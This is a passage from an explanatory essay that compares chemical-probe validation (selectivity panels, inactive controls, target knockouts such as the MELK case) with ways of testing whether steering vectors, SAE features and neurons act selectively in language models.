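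The follow-up experiments at higher strengths are therefore more informative, though their results are less clear. At the natural length, specificity was 0.02 or 0.03 in all three models, but only Llama's result was precise enough to show that it was below the margin. At twice that length, specificity was 0.06 in Llama, 0.05 in Qwen and 0.14 in OLMo. The OLMo pair passed the margin, but both of its vectors lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian one by more, and the text had lost quality. One pair in Llama reached 0.09 with steering at layer 26, but pairs at neighbouring layers did not.

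The word "interchangeable" in the paper's title is therefore a little strong for the higher doses. Still, the vectors never achieved more than about a sixth of the separation that prompting did, and where they had a clear effect, they mostly pushed both scores in the same direction.

The same method can pass this test with other concepts. Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, and each moved answers towards its own tone. At twice their natural length, the vectors reached a specificity of 0.28 in Llama, 0.22 in OLMo and 0.28 in Qwen, which is 25% to 40% of what prompting achieved for tone. The framework vectors' failure is therefore at least partly due to the frameworks or to how the prompts requested them.

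### What the two vectors have in common

Some geometry explains much of the difference. Any two vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ can be written as

$$v_1 = s + d, \qquad v_2 = s - d ,$$

with a shared part $s = (v_1+v_2)/2$ and a distinctive part $d = (v_1-v_2)/2$. If both vectors have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$, then $\|v_1 - v_2\|^2 = 2 - 2c$. The distinctive part therefore has length

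$$\rho = \|d\| = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}} .$$

For the framework vectors, $\rho$ was about 0.25, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88. The distinctive part made up $\rho^2$, or about 6%, of each vector's squared length, and the shared part made up the rest. The tone vectors had cosines between 0.2 and 0.5, so their distinctive parts made up between 25% and 40% of the squared length.

At low strengths, where effects are roughly proportional to the size of the push, a pair's average specificity is $\rho$ times what a push of the same strength along $d$ alone would achieve. The framework vectors lose three quarters of their potential to separate Kant from utilitarianism before the model responds. Building them differently would hardly have helped, since vectors taken from a linear probe's weights had cosines of 0.97 to 0.99 with the averaged ones.

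Xu and Sun recorded activations under other instructions to find out what the shared part represents. The shared part pointed in much the same direction as the change produced by a request to apply an unnamed ethical framework, and less towards the change produced by a filler paragraph with no moral content. Requests for an economic and a legal perspective also had a large shared part, whose cosine with the ethical one was about 0.7. Even "ethical reasoning" may therefore be too narrow a label, and "apply some stated perspective" fits better.

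One remedy is to discard $s$ and steer along $d$. At its natural length, $d$ recovered only about a tenth of prompting's effect, no more than a random direction as long as the full framework vectors. At four times that natural length, it recovered 19% to 43%, compared with at most 13% for a random direction of similar length. Steering more strongly than this damaged the text. Removing the shared part, much as a chemist might alter the part of a molecule that fits every pocket, makes the tool more selective but leaves it weak.

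Xu and Sun also tried copying activations at every layer from the last token of a Kantian or utilitarian prompt, but this barely separated the frameworks either. They conclude that a written instruction acts through its own tokens, which the model can attend to as it generates text, and that no edit at one position replaces them. These models plainly distinguished the frameworks when asked to, so a direction's failure to separate two concepts is poor evidence that the model doesn't distinguish them.

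### Features that look alike

SAE features have close relatives too, since a dictionary can contain several features with nearly the same label. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a preliminary experiment with features from a cross-layer transcoder, whose dictionary is similar to an SAE's. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, two features for "green" became active. The text that activated both features most strongly was about green, and both promoted green-related words. Turning down one feature changed the answer to "Red", while turning down the other had no effect.

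The feature that had looked inactive was related to the codes that programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, turning the feature down changed the model's answer from the code for green to the code for blue. A researcher would have thought the feature did nothing after testing it only on the grass question, and might have taken it for the model's whole concept of green after testing it only on colour codes.

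Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar features, where only one feature in each group changed the answer to a particular prompt. They asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to identify that feature. It scored 0.457 when given the texts that most activate each feature, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. Adding the words each feature promotes improved the score to 0.446, and also adding the later features each one influences improved it to 0.355. Labels made in the usual way are almost useless for telling similar features apart, at least in these groups, which the researchers chose because they were hard. It is safer to intervene on every candidate with a similar label.

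### Broad panels and side effects

A broad panel covers behaviours that nobody had a particular reason to suspect. *SteeringSafety* (2025) tested five steering methods on three models and took 990 measurements of how behaviours other than the one being steered changed. Of these, 515 showed a harmful change, 343 a beneficial change and 132 no change. Its summary score squares each change, so one change of 10 points counts as much as a hundred changes of 1 point. Harmful changes made up 52% of the cases but 84% of the squared total, so they tended to be larger than beneficial ones.

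For a researcher who wants to know what a direction acts on, an unexpected improvement is as much a warning as an unexpected loss, even though a developer might welcome the 343 improvements.

A tool that passes a selectivity panel once may still fail it on different inputs. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests and to make fewer claims unsupported by their source text. Unrelated abilities and closely related behaviours mostly survived under the original test conditions, but the related behaviours consistently deteriorated when the inputs changed. For a direction meant to reduce needless refusals, the nearest neighbour is refusal of dangerous requests, and a test on one style of request could miss damage to it.

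The best evidence on side effects from individual SAE features comes from a study of MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 16,384 features and steered the model with some of the features whose labels best predicted their activations. They applied each of these at one strength to 7,906 X-ray studies and used a language model to judge how much each report changed on the labelled subject and on everything else.

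Each feature changed its labelled subject and nothing else in at most 11.3% of reports. About 35% of reports showed no change, and for several features more than half the reports changed on other subjects with almost no change on the labelled one. In one case, a feature labelled as notifying doctors of findings by telephone made the model report a small pneumothorax (air leaking around the lung) that the original report had ruled out. A more selective feature, for describing findings without reference to earlier images, removed the comparisons from a report and left the rest nearly intact.

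Some of these changes may not count as off-target effects here. When the researchers amplified a feature for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, the model also mentioned atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung that often accompanies it. If the model inferred the collapse from the fluid, the extra mention resulted from the intended change. Bouzid and colleagues say that most of the other changes had no such explanation. They also note that a vague original report, such as one that says only that there was no significant change, makes any more detailed report look very different.

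The comparison is also lopsided, because it sets one labelled subject against everything else in the report. Even a fairly good tool could therefore cause more off-target changes than on-target ones. But that cannot explain features that altered half the reports and hardly changed the subject they were named after. The labels on those features are a bad guide to the effect of steering.

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, came closer to testing against everything by using the SAE's own dictionary as the panel. They steered Gemma-2-2B with each of 16,384 features in turn, generated 896 short texts each time, fed the texts back through the model, and recorded how much every feature's average activation had changed. Steering with a feature that activated on the names of months also raised features for the digits of years, because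 the month feature responded only to months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next. The largest change was in a feature that is active on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning.

Chalnev and colleagues then used the measurements to build better directions. They trained a linear formula on 50,000 steering vectors to predict the changes each would cause, and used it to construct directions that raise one chosen feature while disturbing the others less. On nine topics, these directions scored an average of 0.36 for staying on topic and coherent, compared with 0.13 for ordinary feature directions and 0.22 for directions made from contrasting prompts. The score doesn't measure selectivity directly. Medicinal chemists work in a similar way, using panel results to guide the design of the next compound.

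### Predicting side effects before steering

Experienced chemists can often spot a troublesome molecule from its structure. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) looked for similar warning signs in 300 SAE features from each of four language models.

A steering direction disturbs whatever it overlaps with, so Duan expected trouble from features whose directions lie close to many others in the dictionary, or that directly promote a wide range of words.

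Duan measured side effects by counting the later features that changed by more than a small threshold and dividing that count by the size of the effect on the output. Duan also measured whether steering pushed the output in a consistent direction across texts. Duan then fitted a model that predicts both measures from statistics available before any steering, and used it to sort unseen features into "clean" and "messy" groups.

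In Llama-3.1-8B, features predicted to be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer later features per unit of effect than those predicted to be messy. The reduction was 13% in GPT-2-small and 4% in Gemma-2-2B, and there was no clear difference in Pythia-70M. The features predicted to be clean also had more consistent effects in GPT-2-small and Pythia-70M, but the difference was unclear in the two larger models. The strongest single predictor of side effects in GPT-2-small was crowding among directions, while in Llama it was the total strength of a feature's direct influence on the next token.

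Once such predictions have been fitted to the model in question, a researcher could use them to choose which features to test first. They can't replace the test, because they estimate how many others a feature will disturb, and a conclusion about what a feature does usually depends on whether it disturbs one particular rival. The count also includes any later features that carry the intended effect, so a low count doesn't quite mean high selectivity.

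### Are single neurons more selective?

Late in 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In a transformer, a neuron computes one number from the residual stream, and the layer multiplies that neuron's fixed vector by the number and adds the result back to the stream. Each neuron therefore already has its own direction. Researchers had turned to SAEs largely because a single neuron often activates on several unrelated kinds of text, which made it seem too unselective to be useful.

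Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes this. From preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, counted separately) have one main role and another 7% have two related ones. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one role. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single role or one that far outweighs the rest, though some have several.

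In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons add to the output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One Llama neuron is active both when the model recalls the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix computing with scripture, but it adds the name "John" to the output in both cases.

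That is a good reason to prefer output-based labels, but the John neuron would still be an unselective tool for studying the model's knowledge of the Bible, because switching it off could also damage an answer about password crackers. A neuron that separates two competing explanations may still have more than one function.

Cammarata's examples show that a neuron can be clean without being selective. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and in a small image model one neuron may cover many kinds of car. It seems fair to call such neurons clean, since they mix in nothing arbitrary, but a selectivity test is meant to catch responses to close relatives like these. A neuron whose only function was "apply an ethical framework" would count as clean but fail the competing-target test, much as JQ1 cannot single out BRD4.

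Selective neurons may also be weak tools on their own. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to stop its prediction error rising by more than 2.9%. Across 23 models, larger ones generally needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This suggests that switching off one neuron will often be too small a change to reveal much. It doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90% figure, which inneratom-ai has yet to test.

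Groups of neurons may do better. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that chosen neurons steer behaviour about as well as trained methods. That result is about efficacy, and trained steering methods are not very selective themselves. One clear advantage of neurons as tools is that they are part of the model, so two researchers who study the same model will find the same ones.

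### Choosing the neighbours

Human kinases form a finite list, and every laboratory can test the same ones. A chemist who has tested a compound against most of them can put a rough limit on what remains unknown. Nobody has such a list of the concepts in a language model. An SAE dictionary is an imperfect substitute because the researcher chooses its size, another training run may produce different features, and many of the labels are doubtful. A selectivity score computed over a dictionary would have the same problems, and a researcher could improve the score by adding irrelevant concepts to the test panel.

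Interpretability researchers can adopt the chemists' habit of testing close relatives first, provided they identify the relatives separately for each claim. Utilitarianism is the right relative to test for the claim that a vector controls Kantian reasoning. For the broader claim that it controls ethical reasoning, the relatives include legal and economic reasoning, and the cosine of 0.7 suggests that the vector might fail there too. The prompts or texts used to build a tool are a good place to look for relatives, since they often differ in more than the intended concept.

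Researchers choose the rivals themselves, so they may always be tempted to pick ones that are easy to beat. A sceptic who thinks of a better rival can build its vector the same way and run the comparison, which takes far less work than making a new compound. Until someone tests more rivals, a direction that has beaten two has been shown to be selective only against those two.

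## Negative controls: inactive compounds and random directions

A selectivity test covers only the other proteins a researcher has thought to test. Negative controls are meant to detect effects that come from the rest. Chemists change a probe just enough to stop it acting on its target, then give the changed version to the same cells at the same dose. If the cells respond as before, the researcher can conclude that the response didn't depend on the target, without knowing which other protein was responsible.

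### The inactive control

UNC1999, a chemical probe for the methyltransferase EZH2, comes with an inactive control, UNC2400. According to Sterling and colleagues, an added methyl group makes UNC2400 more than 1,000 times less potent. Chemists also disrupt binding in other ways. The control for GSK-J4 cannot bind the metal atom in the enzyme, and the control for THZ1 lacks the reactive group that bonds to the kinase CDK7.

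*Inhibiting EZH2 targets atypical teratoid rhabdoid tumor by triggering viral mimicry* tested UNC1999 and UNC2400 on four cell lines from a rare childhood brain tumour. UNC1999 removed the methyl mark that EZH2 puts on histones, without changing the amount of EZH2, and greatly slowed the growth of all four lines. UNC2400 did not significantly reduce the mark. The researchers compared growth under UNC1999 with growth under the solvent alone, to account for the effects of the procedure, and with growth under UNC2400, to account for the effects a very similar molecule has when it can't block EZH2.

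A control is inactive only up to a certain dose. Suppose a probe has a $K_d$ of 10 nanomolar for its target. At 1 micromolar, it occupies 99% of the target, and a control that binds 1,000 times more weakly occupies 9%. A control that binds only 50 times more weakly occupies 67%, which is enough to reproduce much of the real effect and make a good probe look unselective.

### What the chemical change also removes

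Sterling and colleagues describe the ideal control as a compound that no longer acts on the target but keeps every off-target effect. LY303511 came close to this for the BET proteins, because it binds them about as well as LY294002 does but doesn't block PI3 kinase. When both compounds produce the same effect, PI3 kinase is probably not the cause.

A control that produces no effect is harder to interpret. The probe's effect may have needed the target, or the chemical change may have also stopped the molecule from binding the off-target protein that caused the effect. Lee and Schapira (2021) measured this risk in *The Promise and Peril of Chemical Probe Negative Controls*. They compared four unrelated probes with their controls and found that a control could be inactive against up to 80% of its probe's known off-target proteins. They also examined crystal structures of 90 pairs of unrelated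 proteins in which both proteins bind the same molecule. They estimated that in half of cases, adding a methyl group that prevents binding to one protein would also prevent binding to the other.

A short calculation shows how much this weakens the control. Suppose a biologist starts out thinking that the target and an off-target protein are equally likely to have caused an effect. Let $p$ be the chance that the control has lost its action on the off-target protein if that protein is responsible. If the control then produces no effect, the probability that the target was responsible becomes

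$$P = \frac{1}{1+p} .$$

The probability rises from 50% to 91% if $p = 0.1$, but only to 67% if $p = 0.5$ and 56% if $p = 0.8$. The 80% figure is the highest that Lee and Schapira found in four pairs, so it shouldn't be treated as typical of controls, although Sterling and colleagues come close to doing so. The estimate of one half is more worrying because it suggests that the problem is common.

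Chemists could reduce the uncertainty by testing the control on the same proteins as the probe, but they don't always do so. *A chemical biology toolbox to study protein methyltransferases and epigenetic signaling* lists tests of the probe GSK591 on 169 proteins, which revealed eight off-target proteins, including receptors for serotonin and adrenaline. The chemists tested its control, SGC2096, only on 34 methyltransferases, so the results can't show whether it still acts on those receptors. They tested another probe, LLY-283, and its control, LLY-284, more evenly, on 87 and 85 proteins. The Structural Genomics Consortium's *Selectivity data for probe BI-3802 and control BI-5273* also gives panel results for both compounds.

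These panels need careful reading, because a control that bound no protein would look perfect on a data sheet but be little better than solvent as a comparison. The Chemical Probes Portal recommends using inactive controls whenever possible, and describes them as "likely (but not guaranteed)" to share the probe's off-target effects. Lee and Schapira prefer that biologists confirm a result with a second, chemically unrelated probe.

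### Controls for a steering direction

Interpretability researchers have several controls to choose from. Here they are in rough order of strictness:

| Control | What it has in common with the tool | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | The prompts and the scoring | The model behaves this way anyway |
| Random vector of equal length | The size of the push | Any push of this size would do |
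| Shuffled labels | The example texts and the method | Anything built from these texts would do |
| Another direction from the same SAE | The size, and a place in the SAE's dictionary | Any direction the SAE has learned would do |
| Random vector matched on damage | The disruption of unrelated text | Any equally disruptive push would do |

Running the model without steering corresponds to treating cells with the solvent alone. A random vector of the same length as the steering vector is more like an unrelated molecule than like UNC2400, because it is nearly orthogonal to any given direction. In a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the cosine similarity between the two typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016.

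Shuffling the labels brings the control closer to the tool. The researcher takes the same $n$ pairs of prompts, flips a coin for each pair to decide which member counts as positive, and averages as before:

$$v_{\text{shuffled}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}), \qquad s_i = \pm 1 .$$

If this vector steers the model as well as the real one, the concept that separates the two sets of prompts wasn't needed.

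As a control for an SAE feature, the researcher can apply another feature's direction at the same tokens and with the same strength. Feature directions are more likely than random vectors to affect something the model uses.

The last control in the table allows for the fact that two pushes of equal size can do very different amounts of damage. The researcher picks prompts that have nothing to do with the concept and measures how far steering changes the model's prediction of the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

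$$D = \sum_t p_0(t)\,\log\frac{p_0(t)}{p_\alpha(t)} ,$$

where $p_0(t)$ and $p_\alpha(t)$ are the probabilities of token $t$ without and with steering. The researcher then makes a random vector stronger or weaker until its $D$ matches that of the real direction.

None of these controls is a near-copy of the tool. In principle, a researcher could make one by subtraction. If the model represents the target along a direction $w$ of length 1, then

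$$d_0 = d - (w \cdot d)\,w$$

has no overlap with the target. Its overlap with a rival direction $u$ is $u \cdot d - (w \cdot d)(w \cdot u)$, which is the same as before only if $w$ and $u$ are at right angles. So the subtraction also changes the tool's action on rivals that resemble the target, much as a methyl group that blocks one pocket often blocks another. There is a more basic difficulty, which is that a researcher who already knew $w$ would have little need for the test. Xu and Sun's comparison with a rival concept is a practical substitute, because the rival's vector keeps most of what the two have in common.

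### Suppressing personal data

Language models sometimes repeat personal details from their training data. Researchers have tried to prevent this by turning down SAE features that seem to represent such details, and have usually judged it a success if the details became less probable or leaked less often. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a drop shows that the chosen features were responsible.

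They trained three models on invented clinical notes that ended with a patient's name, ID number, phone number and email address. They also trained SAEs at three layers of each model, which gave 36 combinations of model, layer and type of detail. For each combination, they chose the feature active near the detail that most lowered the detail's log-probability. They then tested that feature on 50 other patients and nine ways of wording the prompt.

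To suppress a detail, they subtracted twice the feature's contribution from the activation:

$$h' = h - 2\,z_j d_j .$$

Subtracting it once would switch the feature off, so subtracting it twice reverses the feature. The control result is the average over three random directions of the same size, each applied at the same tokens.

A feature had to meet two kinds of standard. The first was the size of the effect. The average log-probability of the detail's tokens had to fall by at least 0.3, which makes each token about 26% less likely, and a second measure had to rise by at least 1:

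$$b = \sum_t \log_2(\text{rank}_t) .$$

Here $\text{rank}_t$ is the position of the correct token in the model's list of likely next tokens. If one token drops from first place to second, $b$ rises by 1. This measure is useful because a detail can become less probable and still be the model's first guess.

The second standard was a selectivity ratio,

$$\mathrm{Sel} = \frac{|\text{change caused by the feature}|}{|\text{change caused by random directions}|} ,$$

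which had to be at least 5 on both measures.

Judged on log-probability alone, 17 of the 36 cases passed. Only one met every criterion, and lowering the required ratio to 2 would have added two more. In 8 of the 17 cases that passed on log-probability, the random directions lowered it more than the chosen feature did. Lee and colleagues had chosen the features for their effect on log-probability, which should have given the features an advantage.

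They also compared four features, all chosen to suppress names, with 20 other directions from the same SAE:

| Model and layer | Change from the feature | Change from random directions | Ratio | Other SAE directions that did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | 1,995 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | 2.32 | 14 of 20 |
| Qwen, layer 18 | −1.38 | −0.88 | 1.56 | 2 of 20 |
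| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.81 | −7.52 | 0.37 | 20 of 20 |

The Gemma feature would have counted as a success on log-probability alone, but random directions and every other SAE direction suppressed names far more strongly. The feature also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 67.5% to 45%, and on a set of medical exam questions from 60.5% to 34.5%. A model this damaged is worse at predicting almost anything, including a patient's name.

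In layer 8 of Llama, 14 of the 20 other SAE directions suppressed names better than the feature did, so it was worse than a typical direction in its own dictionary. Comparing it only with random directions would have suggested modest selectivity, because its effect was more than twice theirs. The feature failed the formal test either way, since it had already missed the required ratio of 5.

The feature in layer 16 of Llama suppressed names in all nine wordings, including a Korean one. None of the 20 other directions had a comparable effect, and accuracy on three benchmarks changed by no more than one percentage point. This is good evidence that the effect depends on that particular direction. It doesn't establish that the feature represents only this kind of name, since Lee and colleagues didn't test it against features for other kinds, such as the names of places or companies.

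The ratio of 1,995 shouldn't be taken literally, because random directions had almost no effect in that case and dividing by a number close to zero gives a very large ratio. A Qwen feature for ID numbers had a ratio of 115 although it lowered the log-probability by only 0.014. Ratios are useful only alongside a minimum effect size, which Lee and colleagues required.

Some of the failures may be due to dose. The researchers set each push at twice the feature's own contribution. At that strength, random directions did almost nothing in layer 16 of Llama but caused severe damage in layer 20 of Gemma. Strength clearly mattered for the Qwen feature in the table, which did better than random directions when the researchers subtracted its contribution once or twice, but worse when they subtracted it three or more times.

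Choosing features by their effect led to the same feature being selected for names, ID numbers, phone numbers and email addresses in three of the nine combinations of model and layer. Each of these features affected names most, and Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that it isn't just a general marker for personal data. But in all three combinations, random directions also affected names more than they affected the other details on average, so names may simply be easier to disrupt.

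Lee and colleagues compare their results with PrivacyScalpel, an earlier method that used SAE features to reduce leaked email addresses from 5.15% to zero while keeping more than 99% of the model's performance. Without a control, this result can't show that the features represent email addresses, because the intervention might have made the model worse at writing addresses of any kind. A developer might still be satisfied with it, just as a doctor might be with an unselective drug.

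### The mediation test

Lee and colleagues added a second experiment to avoid choosing and judging features by the same measure. This time they took the five features most often active at the token just before each detail, which gave 180 candidates. They then used causal mediation analysis, a method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For each candidate, they used 50 pairs of texts, one with the original detail and one with a substitute, for a total of 9,000 runs. Writing $L$ for the log-probability of the original detail, they defined

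$$\mathrm{TE} = L(\text{original text}) - L(\text{substitute text}),$$

$$R_f = L(\text{original text, feature off}) - L(\text{substitute text}).$$

$\mathrm{TE}$ is the total effect, and $R_f$ is what remains of it after the feature is switched off. A feature counted as indistinguishable from random if $R_f$ was between half and twice what remained after a random change of the same size. Of the 150 candidates with a large enough total effect to test, 146 were indistinguishable from random. The other four were candidates for names in Gemma.

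This test too easily classes a feature as no better than a random direction. It compares the effect that remains after switching off the feature with the effect that remains after a random change. If the feature carries only a small part of the effect, both amounts will be close to the total and their ratio will be close to 1. In general, a feature has to remove around half the effect to stand out. For email addresses in Gemma, the total effect was 2.580. On average, 2.504 remained after switching off a candidate feature and 2.574 after a random change. The candidates had therefore removed more than ten times as much as the random changes (0.076 against 0.006), but the test classed every candidate as indistinguishable from random. The experiment shows that single features rarely carry most of the effect, but not that they do no more than random directions.

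The total effect may not have measured memorisation, as Lee and colleagues interpret it. None of the patients in the test had appeared in the notes used to train the models. The researchers found the effect consistently only for email addresses, which they had generated from the patients' names, so a model that had just read a name could have worked out much of the address. This doesn't affect the comparisons with random directions in the main experiment, but it makes those results evidence about suppressing personal details in general rather than memorised ones.

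### Directions made from contrasting prompts

The controls gave a much more favourable result in *How Far Can You Steer?*, which covered seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, in four models. The model had to choose between two answers, one that showed the behaviour and one that didn't, so the average effect of 0.124 means that steering made the intended answer 12.4 percentage points more likely. In each of its 109 settings, the study compared the real direction with 20 directions of each kind:

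| Control | Average shift | Settings where the real direction beat the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | about 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | about 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
| Random, matched on damage | about 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

The control matched on damage follows an idea from *SteerCheck*. For each behaviour, the study adjusted each random direction until its average $D$ on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours was within 10% of the real direction's. This worked for almost 95% of the random directions.

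The average over many random directions should be close to zero even if each one has a large effect, because every direction has an equally likely opposite that will tend to shift the answers the other way. The last column is more informative than the averages because it accounts for the spread. With only 20 directions per setting, the 97.5th percentile is a rough figure, and the study treats it as a description, not a significance test. Even so, the real directions had effects above it in most settings, whichever control was used.

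It may seem odd that shuffled labels were harder to beat than random directions matched on damage. The way the study built them offers a likely explanation. Suppose each pair of prompts differs by a common part $\mu$, which carries the concept, plus a part that varies from pair to pair and has a typical length $\sigma$. Shuffling the labels shrinks both parts by about the same factor, $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the study then scaled the shuffled vector back up to full length. The typical overlap between the shuffled direction and the real one is therefore about

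$$\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2+\sigma^2}} ,$$

however many pairs there are. If $\|\mu\|$ and $\sigma$ are equal, this is about 0.7, pointing towards the concept half the time and away from it the other half. Some of the shuffled directions may thus have been good copies of the real direction, like an inactive control that still blocks the target. Researchers who use this control should check its overlap with the real direction, or shuffle so that exactly half the pairs are reversed.

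Several differences between the two studies could explain their opposite results. *How Far Can You Steer?* chose strengths that kept the estimated loss of accuracy on three benchmarks within a fixed limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, while Lee and colleagues used a fixed multiple of each feature's activation. The studies also used different methods to find their directions. The choice of measure probably matters too. Damage to a model nearly always makes a specific name or phone number less probable, so random directions count as suppressing it. When the measure is a choice between two answers, damage has no inherent tendency to favour the intended one.

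The advantage of a two-answer test disappears when the model writes freely. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, a language model also scored written answers from 0 to 4 for three of the behaviours. The average flattery score was 1.35 when the researchers steered away from flattery, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when they steered towards it. But the average score for hallucination, or making things up, rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way they steered. If this small rise is real, it looks more like damage than control over hallucination. Reversing the sign of a direction takes little work, and here it revealed a problem that did not show up in the two-answer questions.

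### Random parts in a whole dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues trained partly random SAEs to compare with ordinary ones, and these serve as a negative control for a whole dictionary. In one version, the directions in the dictionary were random and fixed. In another, each feature's response to the activations was random, and the SAE could learn only the threshold for activating the feature and the direction it wrote. In a third, which they called "soft-frozen", the directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

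| Test | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts | Score without any skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Classifying texts with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | about 0.5 |

The interpretability test scores feature labels much as Paulo and colleagues did. The causal editing test measures whether researchers can change one fact and leave others alone. For example, they replace some of the features active on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

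The close match in causal editing comes from the soft-frozen version, whose directions are much less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have an overlap of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B typically overlap by only 0.02. Training therefore had plenty of room to turn a random direction partly towards a useful one. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs may also learn mainly through small adjustments to their starting directions. Even if they do, that wouldn't show that random directions work just as well.

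The stricter versions did worse on some tests. With fully random directions, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and causal editing to between 0.57 and 0.62, which is not far above doing nothing. With random responses, causal editing reached 0.63, and only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. But on classifying texts, an SAE with random directions scored 0.70 at one sparsity level, the same as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues explain that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

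Korznikov and colleagues tested the question more directly on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated activations by adding about 20 of them at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity, then checked how many of the directions each recovered. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs captured 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, called TopK, recovered 43%.

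When all the directions were equally common, one of the weaker designs recovered 3 of the 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9%. The design of the SAE therefore matters a great deal, and good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. Directions in the artificial data typically overlapped by 0.1, compared with 0.02 in a real model. This may have made the task harder than necessary, although TopK's success shows that it was possible.

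Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs. They want new SAE designs to beat the partly random versions by a clear margin before anyone treats high scores as evidence of meaningful features. This would be a sensible minimum for an SAE as a whole, but a researcher who steers with one feature still needs a control for that feature, because the SAE's average scores don't show whether that feature is a good tool or does worse than its neighbours.

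## Removing the target and using a second tool

An inactive control can mislead because changing a compound's structure may also change its off-target effects. Biologists can instead remove the compound's target from the cells. If the compound still has its full effect, it must be acting through something else.

Biologists also need to know what losing the target does by itself. The two results together point to different explanations:

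| Does losing the target have the same effect as the tool? | Does the tool still work without the target? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The effect runs through the target |
| Yes | Yes | The target matters, but the tool also has another route |
| No | Yes | The effect runs through something else |
| No | No | The tool needs the target but does more than switch it off |

The last row covers compounds that turn a protein into something harmful, so that a blocked protein does more damage than a missing one.

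### MELK and OTS167

Many tumours make unusually large amounts of a kinase called MELK. More than a dozen papers had reported that cancer cells stop growing when biologists knock MELK down by RNA interference or block it with a small molecule. Four clinical trials were testing OTS167, a MELK inhibitor. Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2017), in *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials*, used CRISPR to disable the MELK gene instead.

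Researchers designed seven guide RNAs, which direct the CRISPR enzyme to a chosen place in the DNA, and tried each one in three cell lines. Cells with a damaged MELK gene grew as fast as the controls. In a melanoma line, cells with the damaged gene doubled every 16.8 hours on average, compared with 16.9 hours for cells with the gene intact.

Cells might have adapted to losing MELK while the researchers were growing them. Lin and colleagues therefore mixed edited and unedited cells from 13 cancer cell lines and tracked the share of edited cells from the start. As a positive control, they tested genes that cells need to copy their DNA. In the seven triple-negative breast cancer lines, disabling one of these genes reduced the share of edited cells by a factor of 5 to 100, which showed that the experiment could detect a gene the cells needed. None of the MELK guides reduced it by more than a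 factor of 2.5, and guides aimed at a harmless stretch of DNA had about the same effect. The results were similar in the other six lines.

OTS167 still stopped cells without MELK from growing. In Cal51, a breast cancer line, the concentration needed to halve growth averaged 10 nanomolar in cells with MELK intact and 11 nanomolar in cells with the gene damaged. If the drug had worked through MELK, the cells with the damaged gene should have been resistant.

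The earlier papers had used both inhibitors and RNA interference, which often destroys the messenger RNA of genes other than its target. The chemical and genetic tools had both implicated the wrong protein, MELK, much as compound C and AICAR had both implicated AMPK.

In *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*, Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019) repeated the MELK test on a set of cancer drugs at various stages of clinical testing. Every drug worked just as well without its supposed target.

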